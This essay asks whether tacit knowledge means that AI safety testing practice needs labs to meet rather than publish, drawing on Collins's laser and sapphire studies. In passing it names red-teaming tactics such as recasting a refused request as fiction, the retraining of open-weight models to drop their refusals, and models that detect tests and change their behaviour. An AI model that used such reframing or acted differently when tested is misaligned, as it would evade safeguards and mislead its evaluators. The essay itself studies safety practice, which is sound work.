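# Tacit knowledge and the spread of AI safety practice: what papers cannot convey and whether labs must meet

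## Safety practice, publications and the claim that papers are not enough

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by working together and that nobody has put, or perhaps could put, into words, formulas or diagrams. Sociologists have used the idea since the 1970s to explain why scientists who read an account of an experiment often cannot repeat it. The same difficulty may arise in AI safety. AI developers publish a good deal about how they test and restrain their models, but it is unclear whether others can learn enough by reading it or whether the people who do the work have to meet. The question is most pressing for Western and Chinese developers, because rivalry between their governments makes it hard for them to meet.

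Suppose a developer's safety team has read every paper on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. The team tests a newly trained model with attacks that worked on other models, and most of them fail. This could mean that the model is safe, or that the testers haven't found the phrasing that works. In one transcript, the model refused a request but gave away half of the answer while refusing, and the testers disagree about whether to count it. The papers report what the researchers found, but may not report how many weeks they spent finding nothing or what made them try the attack that worked.

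### The vocabulary of testing

Safety practice is the work of finding, measuring and limiting the dangers of an AI system. It includes red-teaming, evaluation and safety governance, each with its own terminology.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by over 100 experts, defines red-teaming as a systematic search, by dedicated people, for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. For example, a tester whose request is refused might recast it as a scene in a novel and try again. Testers need persistence as well as ingenuity. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts, so a team that gave up after one or two would overestimate how well the safeguards work.

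An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do. One might consist of two hundred fixed security puzzles, scored by the share the model solves. Another team can later run the same puzzles and compare scores, which is harder to do with red-teaming.

Whether the two numbers mean the same thing depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the full extent of an ability. A model that fails a puzzle when it must answer in one go may solve it once the testers let it run code and correct its errors. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a score of zero across many trials as a likely sign of a broken task, not of an incapable model. A newcomer could easily take the same score as reassuring evidence that the model lacks the ability. Bengio and colleagues define red-teaming and evaluations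 in their glossary but not elicitation, though a low score means little without it.

The numbers also depend on the harness, which in the broad sense is all the software around a model during a test, including whatever supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Anthropic separates the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test, from the agent harness, which lets the model act, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the layer that calls the model and decides when to stop. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a new model that seemed to do much better than its predecessor on a test with database queries, but much of the improvement disappeared after an Anthropic employee fixed a defect in the harness that the new model's habits happened to avoid.

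A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when one appears. A typical clause might commit the developer to hold back any model that gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon until new safeguards have withstood attack. Such a clause has less force once a model has open weights, meaning that the developer has released its trained parameters. Anyone can then download the model, retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests and pass on the result, and the developer cannot recall it.

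### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had already given the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and who may even hold a wrong theory of it and still cycle without trouble.

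He explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People have focal awareness of what they attend to, and subsidiary awareness of what they rely on in order to attend to it. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on his feel for the bat; if he looks at the bat, he misses the stroke. Nobody can rely on a detail in this way and study it at the same time, so an expert who tries to describe the details of a skill has to stop using them as she normally does. She may find that she never knew what they were.

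Teachers do use words to teach skills, and Polanyi addressed this objection. He argued that the pupil must make an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. He also conceded that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill that people already have. But a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still find the knack of combining them.

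Medicine is the closest comparison to AI testing. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi held that this knowledge is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it to patients. Recognising a face is similar. The British police of his day kept a file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the composite was still only one clue among others. If red-teaming resembles diagnosis, a tester who has read thousands of transcripts may see that a model is about to stop refusing, yet be unable to explain what she noticed. The choice of where to attack may be just as hard to explain. Polanyi (1966) wrote in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea to start an inquiry.

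These are analogies, however, and Polanyi's theory alone cannot settle whether papers are enough. He thought that all knowledge rests on tacit understanding, even knowledge of what a single word means. If so, people draw on tacit knowledge whenever they read a paper, yet they still learn a great deal from papers. Anyone who claims that papers are not enough has to show that testers in one lab lack some particular know-how and cannot get it by reading.

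Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, turned Polanyi's idea into something researchers could look for in a laboratory. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) asked why Western physicists had taken about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement. He defined tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulas, diagrams, descriptions or instructions. He observed that experimenters who cannot make a measurement work often succeed after a stay in the laboratory of someone who can. In *The TEA Set*, an earlier study of physicists who built a new kind of laser, Collins (1974) met nobody who had managed it from written sources alone.

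Others can use codified knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, without meeting its author. Collins's definition of tacit knowledge covers both what nobody can write down and what nobody has got round to writing down. Visits also reveal techniques that people keep to themselves. A gap in the literature may have any of these causes, and contact is the obvious remedy only when the knowledge can't be written down. Careless omissions call for better editing, while a lab that withholds details to stay ahead of a competitor needs a reason to share them.

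### What already crosses in writing

A lot of codified knowledge is open to both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites technical reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, as well as the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and anyone can read them. In a system card, a developer describes a model's abilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The reference list cannot show whether a tester in Beijing has ever changed her methods because of an American system card, or whether an American tester has done so because of a Chinese report.

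Code and weights convey more than prose does. A second lab can use an evaluation's code to run the test itself instead of guessing at details the paper left out. It can use the weights of a rival's model to attack that model directly and see where it fails. But it still lacks the record of how the model's makers tested it, such as the attacks they tried and dropped or their arguments over borderline answers.

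People care whether published text and code are enough to spread safety practice because the alternative is much harder and riskier. If they are enough, labs can publish more, translate it and release the test harness along with the score. Otherwise, engineers from rival countries have to watch each other work, and a visitor who learns how a lab tests for dangerous abilities may also learn something about how it builds them.

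There is also little time to find out. As of November 2025, open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. At that pace, a dangerous ability that one company discovers and guards against could appear in a freely downloadable model within about a year, and the people releasing that model would need to know how to look for it.

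### The argument in five premises

The case for contact runs as follows.

1. Part of what makes safety practice work is missing from publications.
2. Better writing would not supply it.
3. It passes by personal contact.
4. No other channel carries it.
5. Its absence makes systems less safe.

Labs therefore need direct contact with each other for good practice to spread and make systems safer. Direct contact here means people from two organisations working together or watching each other work, through visits, secondments or joint tests.

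Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. Collins noted that scientific papers conventionally leave out how hard a result was to get, since an author who admits to months of failure looks weak. Anthropic's guide describes another source of gaps, which is that two engineers can read the same specification and form different ideas of how the system should behave in unusual cases.

The same two sources count against premise 2, that better writing would not help. Anthropic's remedy for the ambiguous specification is a suite of tests that defines the expected behaviour, which is more codified knowledge. Collins suggested that authors add a few lines on how many months and failed runs a result took, and thought this would help readers who could not arrange a visit. These remedies may not supply everything, but a defender of premise 2 has to identify some know-how that would still be missing after authors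 had done their best.

Premise 3 risks being true only by definition, because Collins defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that passes by personal contact. It does not follow that what is missing from papers on red-teaming is tacit knowledge. Some of it may be knowledge that nobody has yet. Bengio and colleagues say that methods for measuring the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI are at an early stage, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentions models that can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Visiting another lab will not help much with a problem that lab has not solved either.

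Premise 4, that no other channel will do, looks the weakest of the five. Even if people must meet, it doesn't follow that labs must. An engineer who changes jobs brings her habits to her new colleagues in person, without any contact between the two employers. Outside testers who work with several developers might do the same. Collins also described how a difficult procedure can become "turnkey", when someone packages it so well that users no longer need the skill. A good harness may remove the need for some of the skill in evaluation.

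Premise 5, which connects know-how to safety, is hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk. Without a trustworthy measure of how safe a model is, it is hard to show that labs with better-connected testers produce safer ones. Weak incentives add to the difficulty, because a company may know how to test its model but ship it untested when a competitor is about to launch. A visitor who shared testing know-how would not solve that problem.

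### How necessary is necessary?

The conclusion also depends a good deal on what "necessary" means. In its strongest sense, it means that a lab without contact could never acquire good practice, however long it tried. A single lab that acquired it alone would refute this claim, which is very probably false, since the first people to red-team a language model had no experienced colleague to visit. Collins did not claim this even about lasers. He allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading about it, and he later wrote that scientists can repeat a difficult measurement by inventing a new method or reinventing the old one.

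A more plausible claim is that a lab could work things out alone but not in the time available. This depends on how long independent discovery takes and how long the lab has. For the developer with a model to test on Monday, the deadline is its release date. For everyone else, it may be the date a comparable open-weight model appears. The sapphire measurement took about twenty years to reach the West. Collins blamed missing tacit knowledge for only some of that delay, but even a tenth of it would span several generations of AI models. Defending this claim requires evidence of how quickly the know-how arrived, not just that it eventually did.

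The weakest claim is that labs without contact with other labs learn more slowly or end up somewhat worse at safety work. This is plausible but commits its supporters to little. It matters which of the two a lab would suffer, because a few weeks' delay may be tolerable where a missed attack is not. If contact is helpful but not essential, its supporters also have to show that a programme of visits improves safety more than spending the same money on fuller reports, shared test software or hiring people who already have the skill.

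## What the laser studies found

Collins came to his view of personal contact by studying groups of physicists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. He began around 1970 as a master's student at the University of Essex, where one of the groups worked, and for his doctorate he traced the know-how across the Atlantic to the laboratory where it started. His study is good evidence that the papers on this laser left out something builders needed, but weaker evidence that better papers would have left it out too.

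### A laser that an arc can ruin

A gas laser needs an electric current to excite its gas molecules, which then give out light. Mirrors at either end send the light back and forth through the gas until it builds into a beam. Gas at higher pressure has more molecules in the same space, so in the late 1960s laboratories in many countries were raising the pressure to get more power. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got past about half that pressure. The first version had been working since early 1968, but it stayed secret for two years.

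Earlier attempts had failed because of arcs. The current has to spread evenly through the gas to excite it properly, but above a few thousandths of an atmosphere it tends to collapse into an arc, a thin spark that leaves most of the gas unexcited. The Canadians used pulses of current too short for an arc to form. They also sent the current across the tube instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable and gave the device its name, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. Builders called the first design "pin-bar", after the shape of its electrodes. A later design, the "double discharge" laser, used a small preliminary discharge to prepare the gas for the main one.

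A university department could afford to build a TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, much of it for items that any laser laboratory already had. Someone who had built a pin-bar laser before could build another in a few days, though a double-discharge laser might take several weeks.

Builders could also tell whether they had succeeded. Collins recalled in *Harry's Code*, an interview with Jomisko (2013), that a working TEA laser would make a lump of concrete smoke. He could therefore tell, without relying on anyone's opinion, which laboratories had acquired the skill. A red team whose attacks have all failed has no equivalent test of its skill.

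### How Collins found the builders

In the summer of 1971, about eighteen months after the TEA laser was announced and before anyone could buy one, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Five were university departments and two were government laboratories, which he gave the invented names "Grimbledon", a defence laboratory, and "Whitehall". He also gave the university departments invented names, and called the Canadian laboratory where the laser originated "Origin".

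He found the seven laboratories by asking at each one for the names of others. This method could miss a group that nobody else had heard of, so he ran three more searches. He sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications to the Science Research Council, and looked for articles that cited the original papers. These searches turned up three, four and one of the seven laboratories respectively, and no new ones.

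Collins then interviewed members of each laboratory at length, usually with a tour and much technical discussion. The lasers differed visibly from one laboratory to the next, so he could ask where each feature had come from. He later held interviews at the five North American laboratories, including Origin, that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

### What the successful builders had in common

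None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory in the study apart from Origin had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or somebody moving between laboratories. Collins drew the main transfers of information as a network of twelve links, four of which were long-term moves of people on visiting fellowships, student placements or periods of work at the source laboratory. He called the finding "a very clean result" in an interview about his career, Fetz and Collins's *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018).

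Physicists could read about who had done what, but most already knew from conferences. The main exception was the original news from Canada, which most British builders got from a short note in *New Scientist*. A journal had turned down Origin's first article after a referee found it not particularly interesting. The first full article came out in June 1970, with more detail than the news reports but not enough for anyone to build a laser from it.

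Two details from the workshops show how a builder could have the right information and still fail.

The first concerns inductance, the tendency of a circuit to oppose sudden changes in current. A circuit with too much of it cannot deliver the very short pulse that a TEA laser needs. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained how a careful reader would go wrong. The circuit diagram showed a lead joining the top electrode to a capacitor, which stores the charge for the pulse. Because the capacitor was big and heavy, the reader naturally stood it on the bench. This made the lead too long and its inductance too high, so the laser looked right but did nothing. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode.

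Collins watched this happen while working with Bob Harrison, who was building his first TEA laser, and the two published a paper on the experience in 1975. Harrison was better placed than a reader with only a diagram, because he knew that the leads from the top capacitors had to be "short". *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) recounts that he made them short by his own standards, and the laser would not work. He eventually discovered that experienced builders meant leads so short that he had to mount the capacitors upside down in a strong steel frame above the bench, with their terminals very near the electrode. Builders later came to understand the leads in terms of inductance and settled on a length of eight inches or less.

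The eight-inch rule fits on one line of a paper, so words could always express this know-how. But while builders knew only that "short" leads worked, no author could have supplied the figure. The second premise of the case for contact, that better writing would not help, was therefore true of the leads only until builders learned the figure.

Experts at the source could be just as unaware of what they relied on. A spokesman at Origin told Collins about a laser at another laboratory whose success depended on the inductance of its transformer. People thought the transformer hardly mattered, and he recognized its importance only because of his previous experience. One of the developers of the double-discharge laser had four mutually contradictory theories of how it worked.

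The electrodes also caused trouble. One model of double-discharge laser needed electrodes with a particular curved shape, known as a Rogowski profile. Its makers passed on equations for the curve and gave the impression that builders had to follow it very exactly. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory cut rough templates and filed the metal to match, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that the first laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to others at its own level. That sum was as much as the equipment for an entire laser might cost.

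This example is often useful to people who favour contact, but it also shows that contact can spread mistakes. The struggling laboratory had picked up a mistaken belief from the source. The makers honestly believed that precision mattered because their own precise electrodes had worked. Contact with a second group, whose carelessly made electrodes had also worked, would have corrected the mistake. An AI developer who learned red-teaming from a single experienced team could pick up that team's superstitions in the same way.

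### Middlemen and failed apprentices

Collins returned to the lasers in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. In a passage reproduced on a course page titled *Collins*, he repeated his finding about written sources and added two others. Nobody succeeded in building a laser when their informant was a "middle man" who had not built one himself. Even when the informant had built one and seemed to talk freely, the learner was unlikely to succeed without extended contact, and sometimes failed despite it.

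The conclusion about middlemen rests on few cases. In 1974 Collins mentioned two accounts of people who tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Both attempts failed, but that could easily be bad luck, especially with a device that so often failed for people who had received good instruction. If the pattern is general, it limits who can spread a practice. A consultant who had read every internal document at a leading AI company and interviewed its red-teamers might still be unable to teach another company to do what they do.

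It often failed. One British group, which took up the laser too late to be in the study, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser from elsewhere. Theirs did not work, they could not explain why, and they gave up. Another physicist said that laboratories rarely demonstrated their big lasers because the lasers ran perhaps one day in five. *Changing Order* describes the flow of knowledge as invisible and capricious. Builders did not know whether they had acquired the skill until they switched the laser on, and two learners with similar relationships to a teacher could get different results.

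Contact also took up the time of the people who had the skill. One of the inventors told Collins that requests to speak at conferences and lectures had stopped his development programme for a full year, in which he estimated he had travelled 86,000 miles. Grimbledon became harder to approach as enquiries increased. Spreading safety practice through visits would likewise take the few people who are best at it away from work on their own models.

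### Did the papers fail because their authors held back?

Many of the scientists who wrote about the laser were not trying to teach anyone. Collins thought that the early articles did little more than claim to have got there first, and some of his interviewees considered them more misleading than helpful. A member of Origin said openly that an article contains enough to prove that you have done it, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A reader's failure with such an article therefore doesn't show what writing is unable to convey.

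Builders also held back in person. Some hosts showed visitors only part of the apparatus, although nearly everybody claimed to be open to visitors and nobody reported being refused a visit outright. Others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept information from visitors who didn't know which questions to ask. One laboratory let Collins see a piece of equipment that it had kept from a visiting scientist, presumably because Collins was not a competitor.

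Collins found no military or commercial motive for secrecy about the laser's design in Britain, but the universities felt they were competing, and small groups worried that larger ones would pick up their ideas and get ahead. When he first surveyed the laboratories, eight of the fifteen pairs among the six other than Grimbledon had not heard of each other's work on the laser. They learned of each other through his interviews, but none got in touch. Later he deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and again nobody followed it up.

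Grimbledon was the exception because it was so far ahead and had such resources that British universities posed no threat to its prestige, and it became the place the others learned from. Other links came from friendship and old favours. Six of the twelve links followed earlier exchanges on other subjects, and one North American link existed because a scientist at one laboratory had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other. The only link that began with a letter from a stranger was fragile until the laboratories started sending students.

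It is therefore hard to say how much of the missing knowledge was tacit in the sense of being difficult to write down. Some cases are clear. Nobody was hiding the importance of the transformer, and the makers of the Rogowski electrodes had no reason to invent a requirement for precision, but one laboratory knew how its laser damaged mirrors and chose not to show a visitor. Collins never counted how many failures came from each cause. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* he classed deliberate concealment as a kind of tacit knowledge, using the laser builders' remarks as his illustration, because visitors often pick up secrets the way they pick up skills, by standing close and watching. He also admitted there that his early studies had paid too little attention to the different types of tacit knowledge.

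The distinction matters for rival AI developers. If concealment was the main obstacle among the laser builders, a visitor to a rival lab would mostly have seen what the host wanted to show. The study suggests that contact works best where the host has little to fear or already trusts the guest, and few pairs of competing companies meet either condition.

### Could a reader have succeeded?

Collins's strongest finding is that no group built the laser from the literature alone, which depends on his having found every group that tried. He found laboratories mainly by asking other laboratories, so he was likely to miss a group that had succeeded without speaking to anyone. He saw this problem and ran the three extra searches to address it, but each found only some of the seven laboratories he knew about. If the searches were independent of each other and as likely to find an isolated group as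 a connected one, then at those rates all three would still have missed such a group about one time in five.

The sample was small, with seven laboratories in Britain and five in North America, and Collins said they were untypical. The field was new, so builders had learned little of the necessary skill as students, and much of the knowledge was visible in pieces of hardware. He thought this made it an unusually good place to illustrate his thesis, which is also a reason not to generalise from it too fast. He had expected to find that people learn laser building much as they learn a language, an idea he took from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch. Fetz and Collins record that the words "tacit knowledge" were added to the paper only after a referee suggested them. The findings may still be right, but a sceptic would like to see the same interviews done by someone who expected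 the papers to be enough.

The laser studies also cannot show whether contact was indispensable or merely quicker, because help was available. Physicists whose lasers would not fire could have kept adjusting them for another year, but they sensibly rang Grimbledon instead. Their success would have come after contact in either case. To tell the two apart, Collins would have needed laboratories that could not get help and kept trying, and he had none to study.

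The nearest thing to such a case points towards reinvention. Grimbledon and a French laboratory each built a double-discharge laser no more than six months after Origin. Origin had its second generation of lasers working by autumn 1968, and if the six months run from then, both laboratories succeeded while the Canadian work was still secret. Oddly, neither seems to have thought of the simpler pin-bar design. The example is imperfect because Collins lists Grimbledon among the laboratories that learned by contact, but it suggests that a well-equipped group with experience of similar devices was close to building the laser without help.

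By 1974 there was an article written to help readers succeed in building the laser, which made it the fairest test of what writing could convey. It had scale drawings, coordinates for the curves, photographs, instructions for making the tool that cut the electrodes, and manufacturers' part numbers. A group at an American university set out to follow it and began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to hire someone else to do the machining. Collins did not yet know whether their laser would work.

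The call could support either side. The article already gave the tolerances, so the readers wanted to know whether to believe them, a shrewd question given the history of the Rogowski electrodes. They also came away with a different material and a different machining plan, neither of which was in the article. But all this took only a telephone call, and if a thorough article and one conversation are enough, labs don't need a programme of exchanges.

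Collins later sounded more certain. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, an online essay, quotes him as writing that scientists failed if they relied on published papers alone, even papers with machining instructions and part numbers. He did not say in that passage who these scientists were or how long they tried. They can't have been the American group, who stopped relying on the paper alone when they began making telephone calls. His later recollections were also simpler. In the *Physics Today* interview he called the information in the journals very good and said that nobody succeeded without having spent time in a laboratory with a working laser. The 1974 paper is less favorable about the early articles and counts telephone calls as well as visits. Where the accounts differ, it is the better guide because it was written closest to the events.

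### Which kind of necessity survives

Origin built the laser with no teacher, although others had assured it that the principle could not work, and Grimbledon and the French laboratory came close with the second design. The strongest claim, that a laboratory without contact could never build the laser, is therefore false.

The claim about time holds only in a limited form. In the first couple of years after the announcement, a typical university group needed, in practice, contact with someone who had built a TEA laser, since no group Collins knew of had managed without it. This was true while authors were writing to establish priority and even the best builders did not know which parts of their design mattered. Both conditions were already weakening by 1974, and nobody appears to have measured how long the need for contact outlasted them. AI red-teaming is young enough that even its best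 practitioners do not know which parts of their methods matter, so the comparison is reasonable for now.

The weakest claim, that contact saves time and money, has the best support. Collins's figure of six months for the electrodes is a rough estimate for a single component, but six months is a long delay when open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. The remedy was a conversation with a group that had used a file or a piece of banister rail for its electrodes. The original experts could not have helped, because they still believed that the electrodes' curve had to be exact.

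## Kinds of knowledge that papers leave out

Some laser builders failed because nobody yet knew how short an electrical lead had to be, and others because someone they visited withheld information. In 1974, Collins treated such cases much alike. By 2001 he had distinguished five kinds of tacit knowledge, and he applied them to a measurement that physicists in Moscow could make but those in the West could not.

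### The sapphire that would not ring

A crystal rings when struck, and the more slowly the ringing fades, the higher the crystal's quality factor, or Q. Physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, want mirrors with a high Q. Such a mirror vibrates at a very pure pitch, so less of its own noise spreads into the frequencies where the waves should appear.

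For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but none measured a Q above about 50 million.

To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a single loop of thread or wire inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, switches the field off and watches the vibration fade. In a good crystal, the vibration takes about twenty minutes to fade enough for a reading. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp that grips it or the air left in the chamber lowers the reading. Since hardly anything raises the reading by accident, a careless experimenter gets a low number and may mistake it for a property of sapphire.

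Western physicists could explain their low measurements without blaming their own technique. They could suppose that the Moscow results were wrong or that the Russians had better crystals. Early Russian work on sapphire had been for cruise-missile guidance, and according to Collins, the Moscow group apparently let people go on thinking that it had special crystals from a military programme.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks working on it with twenty different suspensions without getting a Q above about 20 million. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and in mid-June, after another week's work, the group measured a Q of more than 100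 million, the first in the West. A sample of American-grown sapphire did about as well, so the high Q probably didn't depend on special Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

### Five kinds of knowledge in one experiment

The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum, because he could learn most of what he needed that way and save the best vacuum for the final measurement. A published report would normally give only the final figure. Collins was not sure whether to class this as concealed knowledge, which an expert keeps back or a journal has no room for, or as mismatched salience, where the expert doesn't realise that a detail needs saying and the learner doesn't know to ask.

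The length of the thread raised the same doubt. Glasgow had used threads about as long as those planned for the full-size detectors. Checkhov made his as short as he could, because a short thread has fewer natural frequencies, so one is less likely to match the crystal's and drain its energy. A diagram in a book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, had already shown a crystal on a very short suspension, but Collins pointed out that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic.

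The grease is his best example of ostensive knowledge, which people convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting the learner feel, because words and pictures fail. The 1985 book states that a film of fat, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. The right amount is much harder to state. With too much grease the crystal wobbles, and with too little the thread sticks and slips. Checkhov rubbed lard into a thick thread, wiped most of it off, hung the crystal in the thread and took it down. He rehung the crystal on fine silk, which sat in the thin ring of grease that the first thread had left. Sometimes he just ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so their notebooks distinguish "Fred-grease" from "George-grease". After a slightly disappointing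 run, one of them could tell from the look of the band on the crystal that there had not been quite enough grease.

Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that affects the result, though the person who has it doesn't know it matters. Collins saw some of it in how experimenters chose and clamped the thread. Glasgow had been using steel piano wire, and Checkhov supplied fine Chinese silk, which the Russians had found by trial and error to work better than other silks. The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, later suggested that silk tolerates an imperfect clamp because it compresses. Once a habit has been explained in this way, an author can include it in a paper.

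The last kind, uncognised knowledge, covers what people do without knowing how they do it, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. Collins found no sign that this knowledge had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared the broad "language of science". Western and Chinese AI researchers read many of the same technical reports, so uncognised knowledge may be a small obstacle for them too, at least in testing.

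Donald thought his group had learned patience most of all. They used to be tempted to accept a Q when several runs in a morning gave the same figure. Checkhov would spend days making tiny changes to the set-up before he believed such a figure. Patience is an odd item for a list of tacit knowledge, because an author could easily write "expect to spend days on this", and Collins wanted authors to report such things.

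The five kinds also overlap. Collins classed knowing how to grease a thread as mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognised knowledge. This may well be accurate, but it is little help to anyone choosing between arranging a visit and writing a better manual.

### Trust came before success

The Glasgow physicists came to believe the Russian results within a few days of arriving in Moscow in 1998, although they saw no high reading there or for almost a year afterwards. The Russians' care impressed them. When Checkhov worked with them in Glasgow, he correctly predicted that changes would make the reading worse.

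After the three wasted weeks, the group emailed Checkhov, who checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece of sapphire was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that in a study of the paranormal such an excuse would almost count as disproof, but Donald told him that the group still had no doubts.

Trust mattered because the group had to decide how long to keep going. Another physicist told Collins that lining up a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that nobody who tried to set one up would believe it could work without already knowing that it did. In Glasgow, trust in the result kept the physicists at work long enough to repeat it, although people usually think trust comes from a successful repetition.

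They had better grounds for this trust than Checkhov's personal character. The claim broke no law of physics, and a falsely high Q is hard to produce by accident. Without such grounds, they could have wasted years out of loyalty to a sincere but mistaken expert. An AI developer that hears of a dangerous ability in a rival's model, and cannot find it in its own, must also decide when to stop looking. If the rival's model has open weights, though, both teams can test exactly the same model, whereas Glasgow had to consider whether it had the wrong piece of sapphire.

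That wrong piece of sapphire also makes the case harder to interpret. Perhaps no amount of skill would have got a high reading from it, so the three weeks of failure don't necessarily show that the group still lacked skill. The group may have learned enough by the end of the summer of 1998 and lacked only a good crystal. Checkhov supplied thread, crystals, technique and encouragement together, so Collins could not tell which of them made the difference.

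An American group had measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method, and in July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had repeated the Russian results independently, using a support of tungsten wire. If the Australian work was independent, visits from Moscow were not strictly necessary, even for a measurement that several good laboratories had failed to make. But Collins gives that work half a sentence and does not say how long it took or whether the Australians had heard about Glasgow, so we can't tell from it how much time the visits saved.

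### What a change of circumstances could put into words

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins replaced the five kinds with three, which he called relational, somatic and collective. He distinguished them by the obstacle to making the knowledge explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or has not realised what the other person needs to hear. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* gives the example of a doctor who is running late and fails to notice that his patient is annoyed. He would have known if he had paid attention or if she had complained. A change of circumstances is enough to make such knowledge explicit, at least a piece at a time.

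In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins places both concealed knowledge and mismatched salience here. Much of what he had called ostensive or unrecognised knowledge probably belongs here too. For example, a physicist who cared enough could weigh a thread before and after greasing it and publish the difference.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of the human body and brain. Polanyi gave a formula for cycling: a rider who starts to tip over should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of her speed divided by the angle of tilt (r ∝ v²/α). No human can ride by calculating this, but Collins thought that a robot with much faster reactions might, and that building one would make the knowledge explicit. A change of circumstances cannot make this kind of knowledge explicit without scientific work on the task itself.

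*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of the book, objects that a robot that rides a bicycle cannot change what a human cyclist knows. The robot makes the task explicit but leaves her skill as it was. The objection seems right, and it also applies to safety testing. If a company built a program that found attacks as well as its best tester does, it could share the results of her skill by distributing copies. The people who ran the copies would not become good testers by doing so, and they might be helpless when a new model defeated the program.

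Collective tacit knowledge depends on judgements that a person learns by living among those who make them. A martial artist could beat an opponent by hitting him on the head with a baseball bat, but the community decides what counts as a proper move, and this would not. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, yet somebody still has to judge whether an imperfect loaf is good enough. Collins holds that nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may one day explain it. The testers could not agree whether a refusal that gave away half of the answer was a failure, and they would have needed a judgement like the baker's to settle it.

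*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* disputes that groups have knowledge of this kind. It argues that the idea arose when people mistook what an argument logically presupposes for a fact about what a group shares. It proposes to explain the same abilities in social terms, without anything collective. A newcomer would presumably still have to learn these abilities by dealing with other people, so the dispute makes little difference to whether she can learn them from a paper.

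Collins, in his reply to reviewers, counted much of what the laser builders had learned as relational. His best-known evidence that scientists must meet therefore consists largely of knowledge that, by his own later account, people can easily make explicit. This counts against the second premise of the case for contact, that better writing would not supply what is missing, but does not refute it, because some of the knowledge may have been of another kind. Relational knowledge also feels the same as any other kind to a learner who lacks it, and until someone writes it down, he still has to spend time with a person who has it.

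### Is it worth writing down?

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, which they called a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued that most of what people call tacit is merely not worth the trouble of writing down. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* describes their framework as ranging from knowledge that nobody can articulate to knowledge that is fully codified.

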